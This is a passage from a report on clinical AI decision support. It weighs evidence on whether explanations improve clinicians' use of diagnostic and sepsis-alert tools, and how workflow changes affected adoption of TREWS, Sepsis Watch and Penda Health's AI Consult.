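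The ultrasound study is less encouraging. The model's estimates cut the error by nearly eight days, while the explanations cut it by just over one day. The effect of the explanations also varied widely, and some participants did worse with them than without. Participants who said the explanations had helped them were generally those who had improved. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including their age and experience, predicted who would benefit. After the study, participants were less comfortable with using such a tool in their own practice.

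Confidence rose in both experiments. Among the insulin prescribers, it rose from 7.8 out of 10 with the dose alone to 8.5 with the explanation. Greater confidence may help a doctor act promptly on a correct decision, but it also makes a wrong decision harder to reconsider.

### Experiments that favour explanations

The best evidence that explanations can improve decisions comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups that diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group worked alone. The other three received output from GPT-4, which was a diagnosis with little or no explanation for one group, five possible diagnoses with brief justifications for another, and a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning for the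 third.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received the diagnosis with little or no explanation (p = 0.040). This comparison was larger and better designed than the four in the table.

However, the advice itself differed between the groups. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a plain answer, so some of the gain may have come from better advice. Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, the step-by-step version still had an advantage. When they compared only the patients for whom every format was equally right or wrong, the benefit was no longer significant, though this also removed many of the cases in which advice could have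 made a difference.

When both the diagnosis and its justification were wrong, radiologists followed the plain answer 30.6% of the time and the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time. This gives little support to the researchers' conclusion that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. When the model gave a list of possible diagnoses instead, radiologists adopted its wrong first choice in 80% of such cases.

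Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, also found a benefit. Eight sleep specialists marked brief disturbances in overnight recordings with help from either an unexplained model or a transparent version of it. When they used the model to check finished work, the transparent version improved their detection of individual disturbances by a median of about 30% over the unexplained one, but it also took them longer. The transparent version showed the model's confidence as well as its feature attributions, so the gain may not have come from the attributions. The researchers had also trained the model on one of the standards they used to score the specialists, and specialists who agree with the model tend to score higher on that standard.

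*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) does not isolate the effect of explanations, because no group received the AI's advice alone. The 121 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants first diagnosed four patients with the Centor score, a familiar checklist for the infection. They then diagnosed four more using AI advice with one of three additions: the tool's general accuracy figures, feature attributions for the patient's throat image, or similar images.

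Participants recognised only 10% of the patients who had strep throat when they used the checklist, and 60% to 62% when they used the AI. This comparison heavily favours the AI, which labelled each patient positive or negative and was always right. The checklist gave the infected patients a likelihood of only 11% to 17%, so a doctor who took it literally would have answered "negative".

Comparing the three AI groups is more informative. The group given general accuracy figures came closest to receiving unexplained advice, because such figures do not explain an individual result. It recognised as many infections as the other two groups. Participants who saw similar images recognised more of the healthy patients than those who saw feature attributions (90% against 65%), but neither group differed significantly from the one given accuracy figures.

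In the strep throat study, participants agreed with the AI in 63% to 76% of cases, compared with 42% for the checklist. But those who saw accuracy figures or feature attributions reported less trust in the AI than in the checklist, and more often wanted to confirm a negative result with a laboratory test. Measuring only their reported trust would have given the wrong impression of which tool influenced their diagnoses more.

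How far the favourable results in medical imaging support explanations depends on what the studies compared. Ud Din and colleagues classed the effect on decisions as positive in 23 of the 34 studies that measured it directly. One of the 23 tested 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of it changed for the worse. Only eight of the 51 studies in the review had a low risk of bias by the reviewers' standards.

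The type of explanation may matter. The review found more promising results for explanations that show similar past cases, or that set out the evidence for and against a diagnosis, than for heatmaps. With these explanations, clinicians have to compare possibilities instead of looking at a highlighted area. The studies are small, though. In one, seeing similar cases raised the accuracy of 16 readers from 78.8% to 80.9%.

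### When more agreement does harm

An explanation that persuades clinicians to agree with a tool more often can help or harm patients, depending on who is right when clinician and tool disagree. Suppose an explanation persuades a clinician to give way in 20 disagreements, and either the clinician or the tool is right in each. If the tool is right in 80% of those cases, the clinician corrects 16 errors and makes 4 new ones. If it is right in only 30%, the clinician corrects 6 errors and makes 14.

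In a 2023 JAMA experiment, Jabbour and colleagues tested what happens when the tool is systematically wrong. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read patient descriptions and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of these clinicians were randomly assigned to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions without them.

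Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they saw a normal model's predictions with explanations. Their accuracy fell 11.3 points below baseline when the model was deliberately biased, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model's explanations pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood that the model was using bone density to assess the lungs should have discounted its diagnosis.

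Other experiments had similar results. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and heatmaps did not reduce their reliance on incorrect suggestions. In another, with 28 clinicians and breast cancer images, diagnoses were less accurate with more detailed explanations than with the simplest version of the AI. When He and colleagues secretly gave their doctors faulty explanations for ten patients, the benefit of the AI shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors. Explanations can evidently influence decisions, but clinicians in these experiments often failed to tell good explanations from bad ones.

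### An explanation as a second test

An explanation could serve as a second test for patients a sepsis alert has flagged, but only if its reasons look convincing more often when the alert is true than when it is false.

Take a hypothetical tool with a PPV of 13%, the figure for the current Epic model at Michigan. Of 1,000 alerts, 130 are true and 870 are false. Suppose that the reasons look convincing to a nurse for 60% of the true alerts and 30% of the false ones. Convincing reasons then have a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 30 = 2, which means that they double the odds that an alert is true:

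odds before = 0.13 ÷ 0.87 = 0.149; odds after = 0.299; PPV = 0.299 ÷ 1.299 = 23%.

If the reasons instead look convincing for 60% of true alerts and 60% of false alerts, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the PPV does not change.

| | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 130 | 870 | 13% |
| Convincing alerts, if reasons differ between true and false | 78 | 261 | 23% |
| Convincing alerts, if reasons do not differ | 78 | 522 | 13% |

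In the second situation, a nurse who pursued only the convincing alerts would have less work only because she was discarding 40% of all alerts. She could have done equally well by discarding the same number at random. She might still feel more confident about the alerts she kept, because the reasons given for them made sense to her.

A nurse who relied on even the useful reasons would avoid checking 609 false alerts but would also dismiss 52 patients who had sepsis or would develop it. At a PPV of 23%, there would still be more than three false alerts for every true one. The reasons would need a likelihood ratio of about 10 to raise the PPV to 60%, which Kamran and colleagues cite as a possible balance between fatigue and benefit.

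An attribution also adds no new information about the patient, because software computes it from the same measurements and model as the score. A fast heart rate and a high lactate may drive a false alert just as they drive a true one, and then the two explanations would look alike.

An attribution can help a clinician tell true alerts from false ones only when the clinician has information the model lacks. For instance, if a score is high mainly because of poor kidney function, a nurse who knows that the patient has had kidney disease for years can discount it. Clinicians on a ward commonly have this kind of information, but participants in experiments often see little more than the model's inputs. Experiments may therefore underestimate how useful attributions are to clinicians who know their patients.

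Researchers could measure the likelihood ratio directly by showing clinicians both true and false alerts and recording how often the reasons convince them for each type. The ratio would be a better guide to an explanation's value than satisfaction ratings, which could be equally high in both situations in the table.

### Whether clinicians open explanations

In most experiments the explanation is already on the screen, and participants have time to read it. In hospital software, clinicians often have to click a button to see it. If they open the explanations for 10% of alerts, and reading them changes one in five of those decisions, explanations will change decisions for only 2% of all alerts. A trial of the whole tool could easily miss an effect that small, even though the explanations worked well for the clinicians who read them.

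There is little evidence on how often clinicians look at explanations. Interviews suggest that users of the Epic model and TREWS rarely did, but these findings rely on recollection rather than counts. Displaying an explanation also does not guarantee that clinicians will pay useful attention to it. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors looked no more closely at the explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

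The insulin tool could supply better evidence. Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai has used it since December 2022. Doctors who want reasons for a recommended dose can click an "Expand explanation" button to see the ten most important items, but He and colleagues do not report how often doctors clicked it.

Evidence from a deployed system for planning nurses' shifts is closer to what is needed, though it does not concern patient care. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 156 nurses in which those who engaged more with the explanations were also more satisfied with the system. The explanations may have made them more satisfied, or nurses who already liked the system may have been more willing to explore it. In the paper's own experiment with a prototype, shift planners liked the explanations but were not significantly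 more likely to accept the advice.

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed medical imaging studies published up to November 2025 and found no randomised trial of explanations in clinical use. Of the 51 studies they included, four took place in real or nearly real patient care, and none examined whether clinicians lose interest in explanations over time or learn from them when to rely on the tool. The review does not cover scores calculated from patient records, such as sepsis alerts.

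A hospital with a sepsis alert could run such a trial without changing the model. It would show the reasons for each alert only on randomly chosen wards. It would randomize wards rather than patients because a nurse who had seen the reasons for one patient's alert might apply what she learned to the next patient. The software would record how often staff opened the reasons and what they did afterwards. After a year, the hospital could compare how many alerts each group of wards still acted on and how many of those patients had sepsis.

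## How did two sepsis tools that clinicians did not understand come into regular use?

Staff at two American health systems began regularly using machine learning tools for sepsis without understanding how they worked. TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, flags the records of high-risk patients at five Johns Hopkins hospitals in the Maryland and Washington area. Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, shows its scores to specialist nurses, who telephone the doctors. Both cases are evidence that clinicians will sometimes use a model they don't understand. They are weaker evidence that clinicians don't need reasons for a warning, because TREWS displayed some reasons and the Duke nurses looked for their own.

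### How a TREWS alert reaches a doctor

TREWS estimates sepsis risk from data that hospitals routinely record, including vital signs, laboratory results, clinical notes and past illnesses. The developers left antibiotics out of the inputs so that, unlike in the first Epic model, a doctor's decision to prescribe them could not raise the score. They set each hospital's threshold so that the model would have caught 80% of past sepsis cases there.

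At the community hospital where Henry and colleagues interviewed staff, the software issued an alert only when a patient had both a high score and a sign of organ dysfunction. The alert appeared as an icon in the clinician's patient list and did not block the screen or page anyone. A nurse could screen the alert first and pass it on if the patient's mental state had changed or there were signs of a new or worsening infection.

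A doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant who clicked on the icon saw the measurements the model had used, its estimates of the risk of sepsis and death, and the sepsis treatments the patient had already received. The page prompted the clinician to confirm that the patient had sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrived. Clinicians could order treatment from the same page. They could also ignore the icon and keep working.

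Stars marked the measurements that most affected the patient's predicted risk. To choose them, the software replaced each of the patient's values with the population average and calculated how much the predicted risk changed, which is a simple form of feature attribution. The stars did not show clinicians how much each measurement mattered.

The developers also put unusual effort into introducing the tool. They recruited clinicians to promote it, explained to staff how they had built and tested it, and ran the alerts silently to see how many there would be. At the hospital in the interview study, they limited TREWS to the emergency department for about four months while they refined the model and its screens. They attended staff meetings and added a button for clinicians' questions.

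### From 31,591 alerts to 10,644 confirmations

The developers analysed the use of TREWS at all five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. The software screened 469,419 hospital visits and raised alerts in 31,591 of them. Clinicians evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. The next table divides the alerts by whether the researchers later classified the patient as having sepsis.

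| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 |
| Evaluated | 7,603 (95%) | 20,640 (88%) | 28,243 (89%) |
| Confirmed, as a share of those evaluated | 5,388 (71%) | 5,256 (25%) | 10,644 (38%) |

The 89% figure measures how often clinicians entered an evaluation, whether or not they agreed with TREWS, so it counts correct dismissals as use. It also counts any evaluations entered without much thought, but leaves out any doctors who saw the icon and treated the patient without opening the page.

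The researchers classified 25% of the alerts (8,033 of 31,591) as being for patients with sepsis. Among the alerts that clinicians confirmed, the share was about half, because they were 2.8 times as likely to confirm an alert for a patient with sepsis as for one without it. However, they also evaluated 2,215 alerts for patients with sepsis and did not confirm them. These figures may somewhat overstate clinicians' accuracy, because the researchers' definition of sepsis relied partly on orders that indicated a suspected infection. A doctor who confirmed an alert and ordered treatment therefore made it more likely that the patient would count as having sepsis.

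Alerts were also fairly rare, averaging about 13 a day at each of the five hospitals. The 1,965 clinicians who entered evaluations averaged 14 evaluations each over the whole period, although emergency doctors probably entered many more. By comparison, some users of Epic's tool in Chicago saw its alerts more than once a day. The high response to TREWS may be partly due to how little work it required from most users.

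### Which alerts clinicians answered

The developers studied what predicted a prompt evaluation in 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert but received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. Clinicians evaluated 80% of these alerts within three hours.

The developers then looked for predictors of wrongly dismissed alerts among 2,463 that were promptly evaluated and involved patients who later had a substantial course of antibiotics, usually at least four days. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%). Some of these dismissals may have been right at the time, because the question on the page was whether the patient had sepsis at that moment.

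The table gives risk ratios, adjusted for the other factors the developers measured. A ratio of 1.22 means the outcome was 22% more likely when the factor was present.

| Factor | Evaluation within three hours | Dismissal despite sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department clinician | 1.22 | 0.47 |
| Clinician had evaluated another alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 | 0.66 |
| Many alerts on the unit in the past day | 0.94 | No clear difference |
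| Many new admissions | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Few of the key sepsis symptoms | No clear difference | 1.28 |
| Severe acute illness | No clear difference | 1.46 |
| Patient over 70 | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| Evening shift | No clear difference | 1.20 |
| Night shift | No clear difference | 1.19 |

Clinicians responded less often when their unit had recently had many alerts, as expected from alert fatigue. If they would otherwise have evaluated 80% of alerts on time, a ratio of 0.94 would reduce that to 75%. The effect is small, but few units can have had nearly as many alerts as staff elsewhere complained about.

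Recent use of TREWS was more strongly associated with prompt evaluation. Clinicians may have come to trust TREWS as they used it, or those who liked it from the start may have been more likely to have used it recently and to answer the next alert. The result for emergency clinicians also has several possible explanations. They spend more time in the electronic record, so they are more likely to notice an icon, and they see patients early, when the diagnosis is still uncertain.

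The dismissals are better evidence about the effects of opacity. Clinicians evaluated alerts just as quickly for patients with few of the key symptoms (abnormal temperature, abnormal white blood cell count and raised lactate) as for other patients, but were more likely to dismiss them. They also dismissed more alerts for severely ill patients, whose other conditions could have accounted for their symptoms. A convincing explanation should be most valuable in these cases, because the model's warning goes beyond what the doctor can readily see. The starred measurements evidently did not always persuade doctors, though nobody knows how many more alerts they would have dismissed without them.

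The developers suggested that heavy workloads explained the dismissals on late shifts. This is doubtful, since a high number of new admissions made no clear difference. The adjusted ratios are also odd. The day shift's ratio was above 1 too (1.12, not statistically significant), but three shifts that cover the whole day cannot all have more dismissals than the rest of the day. Before adjustment, only the night shift had significantly more dismissals.

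### Faster antibiotics and fewer deaths

The median time from an alert to the first antibiotic order was 1.12 hours shorter, after adjustment, when clinicians evaluated the alert within three hours than when they did not. It was 1.85 hours shorter when they confirmed the alert within three hours than when they dismissed it or did not evaluate it in time.

TREWS may have caused some of this difference, but a doctor who confirms sepsis already believes the patient has it and would probably order antibiotics sooner even without an alert. The group with unconfirmed alerts included doctors who had just recorded that they did not think the patient had sepsis. Leaving out patients who already had an antibiotic order does not solve the problem, because it still includes patients whose doctors were about to place one.

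The mortality result has the same weakness. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, describes a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at the five hospitals. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%. The review notes that other differences between the patients could explain part of the reduction, because clinicians' responses were not randomized.

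Clinicians dismissed more alerts for severely ill patients, who are more likely to die whatever the doctor does, so the unconfirmed group could have had higher mortality for that reason alone. They dismissed fewer alerts for patients over 70, which would have the opposite effect. Adjustment can correct for these differences only to the extent that they are recorded.

Some later accounts overstate the study's evidence. Mirugwe calls it a trial, and Cleveland Clinic (2025) says in a press release that the model's performance and high adoption "led to" the reduction in mortality. All the patients were in hospitals that used TREWS, so comparing them cannot show how many would have died without it.

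There is some randomised evidence that a machine learning alert can speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies, of which only three measured effects on real care. One was a single-centre trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% with standard care. The trial did not test TREWS, but its result makes it more plausible that TREWS speeds up antibiotic treatment.

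### Trust without understanding at Johns Hopkins

In 2018 and 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months. Most could not say how its logic differed from that of an ordinary rule-based alert. Many attributed its greater reliability to the number of measurements it considered, and some wrongly believed that it checked whether those measurements had crossed fixed limits. TREWS had instead learned combinations of risk factors from past patients.

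All 20 clinicians preferred TREWS to the hospital's previous alert, a pop-up that used fixed criteria. One doctor recalled that the old alert kept prompting for another lactate test whenever anyone opened the chart, even after the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. Clinicians described TREWS as a second pair of eyes. It helped emergency staff decide whom to see next and reminded them of treatments that were due, so it could be useful even when the diagnosis was clear.

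Clinicians came to trust the tool by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patient and through recommendations from colleagues or heads of department. Some had seen how the developers tested it, and one emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled their own. Clinicians also valued being able to question the developers and to have the screens and alert sensitivity adjusted to their unit.

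Much of this information is about the tool as a whole, so a clinician can learn it once, in a meeting, and does not have to read it again while a patient is waiting. That may be why clinicians who made little use of the starred measurements, and could do without the model's calculation for an individual patient, still cared how the tool had been developed. One said that anyone using a tool was applying its creators' judgement and therefore needed to know their motivation.

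Doctors said they would follow their own judgement if they disagreed with TREWS. They suggested that evidence from a clinical trial, or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later turned out to have sepsis, could persuade them to act before symptoms appeared. The interviews do not show how a typical hospital would respond, because they took place at one hospital and the researchers chose participants from among clinicians who had answered their invitation, which may have favoured enthusiasts.

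### A nurse between the model and the doctor at Duke

Sepsis Watch is a better test of whether clinicians will use an unexplained score, because it gave no reasons for its predictions. Sandhu and colleagues describe it as a deep learning model trained on about 42,000 hospital stays. Every hour, it estimates each emergency patient's risk of meeting Duke's definition of sepsis within four hours. An application displays each patient as a coloured card: yellow for low risk, orange for medium, red for high, and black for patients who already meet the definition.

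When a card is red or black, a rapid response nurse, who usually helps with deteriorating patients around the hospital, reads the chart and phones the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that staff order and complete the standard tests and treatments.

The researchers interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019, beginning four months after the programme started. Four of the 15 had helped to develop it. The nurses generally considered the model accurate and the application easy to use. The doctors trusted it less. They said it missed some patients with sepsis and flagged others who had a different illness, such as a flare-up of chronic lung disease.

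Doctors also objected to the calls. One said each call was "completely disruptive to workflow", and even less helpful when it contained nothing new. A typical call could tell the doctor nothing new. As one nurse described it, the nurse would mention the patient's cough, note that the doctor had already ordered a lactate test and antibiotics, and ask whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis. Duke later stopped requiring nurses to call when doctors were already treating a patient for sepsis or had clearly ruled it out.

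Even so, doctors found it harder to ignore a person than a pop-up, and reported less alarm fatigue from the calls. Nurses learned to make the calls more acceptable by grouping several patients into one call, avoiding shift changes and asking whether the doctor had time to talk. They also cited details from the chart to show they had looked into the case. These details gave the doctor reasons to consider sepsis, though not necessarily the reasons behind the model's score. Some doctors still wanted to know how the model had reached its prediction, but the nurses could not tell them.

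Neither the nurses nor the doctors had an explanation of the scores, so opacity alone cannot account for the difference between the two groups. Nurses received data on the programme's results, and some saw patients whom the model had flagged later arrive in their intensive care unit. The doctors, by contrast, asked for feedback on cases they had missed and the model had caught. Nurses had also received more training, and several enjoyed the new role, while the doctors had to deal with the interruptions.

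Regular use meant something different at Duke than at Johns Hopkins. At Duke, nurses monitored the cards as part of their job, and doctors used the tool by answering phone calls. Sandhu and colleagues do not report how many calls changed a patient's care, but some doctors said that after a call they watched a patient more closely or ordered tests sooner, even when they did not trust the prediction.

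### Does this mean that opacity does not matter?

Henry and colleagues concluded that clinicians did not see understanding the model's calculations as a main reason for using TREWS. Clinicians might still have used it less if it had shown no reasons on the screen. TREWS showed the contributing measurements, and in their analysis of the five hospitals, its developers suggested that this context might have increased adoption by making the tool seem less like a black box.

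These two views are compatible. A doctor may need to know that a falling blood pressure deserves attention without needing to know how the model combined it with dozens of other values. Clinicians may also have used the list of measurements without thinking of it as an explanation, since glancing at a starred value takes only a few seconds.

Explanations may have been less necessary because the alerts waited until organ dysfunction appeared, so a doctor who doubted one could examine the patient. Similarly, the chest radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed could check an AI tool's mark against a detailed scan. Clinicians might depend much more on explanations from a tool that warned them several hours before any visible sign.

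TREWS may also have succeeded because it was more accurate than the alert it replaced. The hospital had no records from which to calculate the old alert's accuracy, but studies elsewhere found that fewer than 20% of the patients flagged by similar criteria had sepsis. TREWS also ended the pop-ups. Because accuracy, interruptions and the display of reasons all changed together, we cannot tell which change persuaded clinicians to use the tool. Mirugwe gives much of the credit to clinicians' involvement in the design, while accepting that no single cause explains why TREWS did better than Epic's model. That explanation is also plausible, but the effect of clinicians' involvement cannot be separated from the effects of the other changes.

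Financial interests are another reason for caution. Suchi Saria, a senior member of the TREWS team, founded and partly owns Bayesian Health, which sells the tool's commercial successor. Johns Hopkins also holds shares, and a licence agreement entitles the university, Saria and Katharine Henry, the lead author of the interview study, to a share of revenue. A company selling a complex model benefits from the finding that clinicians do not need to understand it. These interests do not make the counts of alerts and evaluations wrong, but they make independent studies at other hospitals more important.

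Duke's experience supports the narrower conclusion that an unexplained score can become part of daily care if a hospital assigns trained nurses to investigate it. Duke made up for the missing explanation partly with nurses' time.

### The tools at other hospitals

The successor to TREWS is now used well beyond Johns Hopkins, including at Cleveland Clinic, the University of Rochester and MemorialCare in California (MedCity News, 2026). By September 2025, Cleveland Clinic had installed it at 13 hospitals and was planning to add more. In a pilot covering more than 3,330 patients at the clinic's Fairview Hospital, the tool produced a tenth as many false alerts as older rule-based tools and identified 46% more cases. Cleveland Clinic has invested in Bayesian Health, which makes the tool. The pilot figures do not measure how clinicians responded to the alerts.

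In April 2026 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the product for sale. The agency's summary (FDA, 2026) describes a test on 7,732 visits at four hospitals. About 3% of the visits involved sepsis, as judged by doctors who reviewed the possible cases. The tool's sensitivity was 79.4% and its specificity was 89.5%. The company had aimed to show with 95% confidence that both were above 80%. It missed that target for sensitivity, but the agency accepted the evidence as a whole.

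Only 11.7% of individual flags were correct. This figure is not directly comparable with the 38% of evaluated alerts that clinicians confirmed at Johns Hopkins, which reflects clinicians' opinions. The 11.7% is based on every flag, including repeated flags for the same patient, and a flag counted as correct only if it came close to the onset of sepsis. If each visit is counted once, the FDA's figures show 185 correctly flagged patients and 784 flagged patients without sepsis, a PPV of about 19%. That is within the range of 13% to 26% that Wong and colleagues found for the current Epic model, although the patients and definitions differed. If the commercial tool is used more, the reason may therefore be something other than fewer false alarms.

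The application still shows clinical factors that may have contributed to each flag, according to the FDA's summary. In Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor*, Saria says that the software will "transparently summarize why this patient was caught". A high rate of use at the new hospitals would therefore not show that clinicians accept unexplained alerts, and neither Cleveland Clinic nor the FDA reports the rate of use there.

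Sepsis Watch has also been tested outside Duke. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied the model to patients from the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. They studied how well the model predicts sepsis there, not whether its scores would be used as they are at Duke. That use would also require nurses with time to read charts and call doctors.

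## Does use change when the workflow changes and the model does not?

Clinicians can respond much more to an AI tool after its owners change how they deliver and promote it. In the clearest case, clinicians in Kenyan clinics began to resolve far more of a tool's warnings within weeks, although its language model stayed the same. Sepsis alerts can speed up treatment when a hospital assigns someone to respond to them, but this evidence is less direct because most studies compare an alert with no alert, not with the same alert delivered differently.

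### A flag for some patients and not for others

The MetroHealth System in Cleveland uses Epic records and had access to the first version of the sepsis model, which did poorly in later independent tests. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) describes two years of preparation there. Staff first ran the model silently in the emergency department for nine months. It would have raised fewer than 12 alerts a day on average, and 53.6% of them would have come before the patient received antibiotics. A committee of emergency doctors, pharmacists and other specialists then agreed on a standard response to sepsis for every patient, whether or not the model had flagged them.

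The hospital next tested the alert on 598 patients between August and December 2019, as Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) report in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*. Whether staff saw the alert depended on the last digit of the patient's internal identification number. For 285 patients, the software notified a pharmacist and displayed a flag on the track board (the screen that lists everyone in the department). For the other 313, the software recorded the alert but did not display it or notify anyone.

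| Median time | Alert hidden | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival to first antibiotic dose | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Alert to antibiotic order | 1.4 hours | 0.6 hours |
| Antibiotic order to dose | 0.7 hours | 0.4 hours |

About 70% of patients in each group received antibiotics, so the alert made treatment earlier but not more common. Patients in the flagged group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. Faster antibiotics may explain only a small part of that gain, because time to antibiotics accounted for about 3% of the variation in this outcome (a correlation of −0.18).

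The result shows that a hospital can benefit from an inaccurate, secret model without explaining it. Staff saw an all-or-none flag, with no score or list of reasons. Tarabichi writes that the team "fought the urge to show numbers" and compares the flag to a laboratory result.

It is weaker evidence about workflow, because patients in the comparison group had no alert at all. To isolate the effect of delivery, the hospital would have had to show the same flag for every patient and notify a pharmacist for only half. The last row of the table is slight evidence that the pharmacist mattered. A doctor who has already ordered antibiotics no longer needs persuading, so the alert must have shortened the time after the order in some other way, such as by prompting a pharmacist to prepare the drug sooner. Nurses who saw the flag may also have hurried.

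The same staff treated both groups, and the standard response applied to both, so the trial may understate what the whole programme achieved. It measured treatment times, not how often staff responded to the flag. It also lasted only four months, which is too short to show sustained use.

### Pressing clinicians to respond in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, in which a large language model reads the clinician's notes and looks for mistakes. The first version, introduced in February 2024, required clinicians to click a button and choose what they wanted feedback on. They used it in about 60% of visits and often did not follow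 correct advice.

The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically instead of on request. Whenever a clinician finishes a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a rationale and a suggested action. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

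Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to this version. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode" and logged warnings that nobody saw. Managers tracked how many visits clinicians "left in red", meaning the model's last response on some part of the visit was still red. Correcting the problem usually turned the response yellow or green.

| Share of visits | Start of the study | End of the study |
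|---|---|---|
| Warnings shown: first response red | 45% | 35% |
| Warnings shown: left in red | 35–40% | 20% |
| Warnings hidden: first response red | 45–50% | 45–50% |
| Warnings hidden: left in red | 35–40% | 40% |

At first, clinicians who received the warnings left about as many visits in red as those who did not. In February, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the software became too slow to be useful when many people used it at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds and made the red warnings appear more reliably. From March, respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, managers contacted clinicians who seldom acted on warnings, and each clinician learned how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'.

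Most of the change came from implementation, in this broad sense. If Penda had only made the model more lenient, or if patients had become easier to treat, the hidden warnings would also have turned red less often. The model gave reasons from the beginning, so a lack of explanations cannot account for the poor response in February or the improvement in March.

It is much harder to say which part of the implementation worked, because the repairs and the coaching overlapped and clinicians were gaining experience throughout. Clinicians made fewer mistakes before any warning appeared, which explains some of the fall in visits left in red. They also resolved a larger share of the warnings that did appear. At the start of the implementation, the number of visits left in red was at least three-quarters of the number that began red, and by the end it was 57%.

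Clinicians could also have learned to write notes that satisfied the model without treating patients any better. Korom and colleagues therefore asked 108 doctors to rate the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Treatment errors were 4% less common among clinicians with the tool than among those without it in February, and 13% less common from March. The reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6% to 16%, but the reduction in errors in choosing tests shrank from 14% to 10%. The reduction in history-taking errors grew from 17% to 32%, and a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that this is the only change too large for chance to readily explain. The raters saw only the notes, so better writing could still explain the results. OpenAI funded the study, and employees of OpenAI and Penda wrote it.

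The friction account only partly explains this success. Faster responses reduced friction, but coaching and peer rankings pressured clinicians to tolerate what remained. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Penda also changed some clinicians' work to fit the tool. They had been writing their notes after the patient left for the pharmacy, and Penda coached them to write during the visit so that the warnings would come in time.

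Four days after that study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began the trial described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It tested a nearly identical tool in Penda's clinics, without any added incentive to follow its advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Korom and colleagues measured response differently, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether clinicians responded less without the added incentive. The tool no longer noticeably lengthened visits, which lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

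Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant before or after adjustment. A co-author quoted in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) said that failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful effect. A clinical officer told the same outlet that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time and still liked having them. Her view suggests that clinicians can keep using a tool even when much of its advice is unhelpful, provided that the advice is seldom wrong and easy to ignore.

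### Who receives the alert

Penda changed several things at once, as did most hospitals that have redesigned their alerts. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review of work published between 2010 and May 2025, did not pool results because the studies differed too much in design, outcome and setting. The evidence for any single design choice therefore comes from individual studies and older reviews of decision support.

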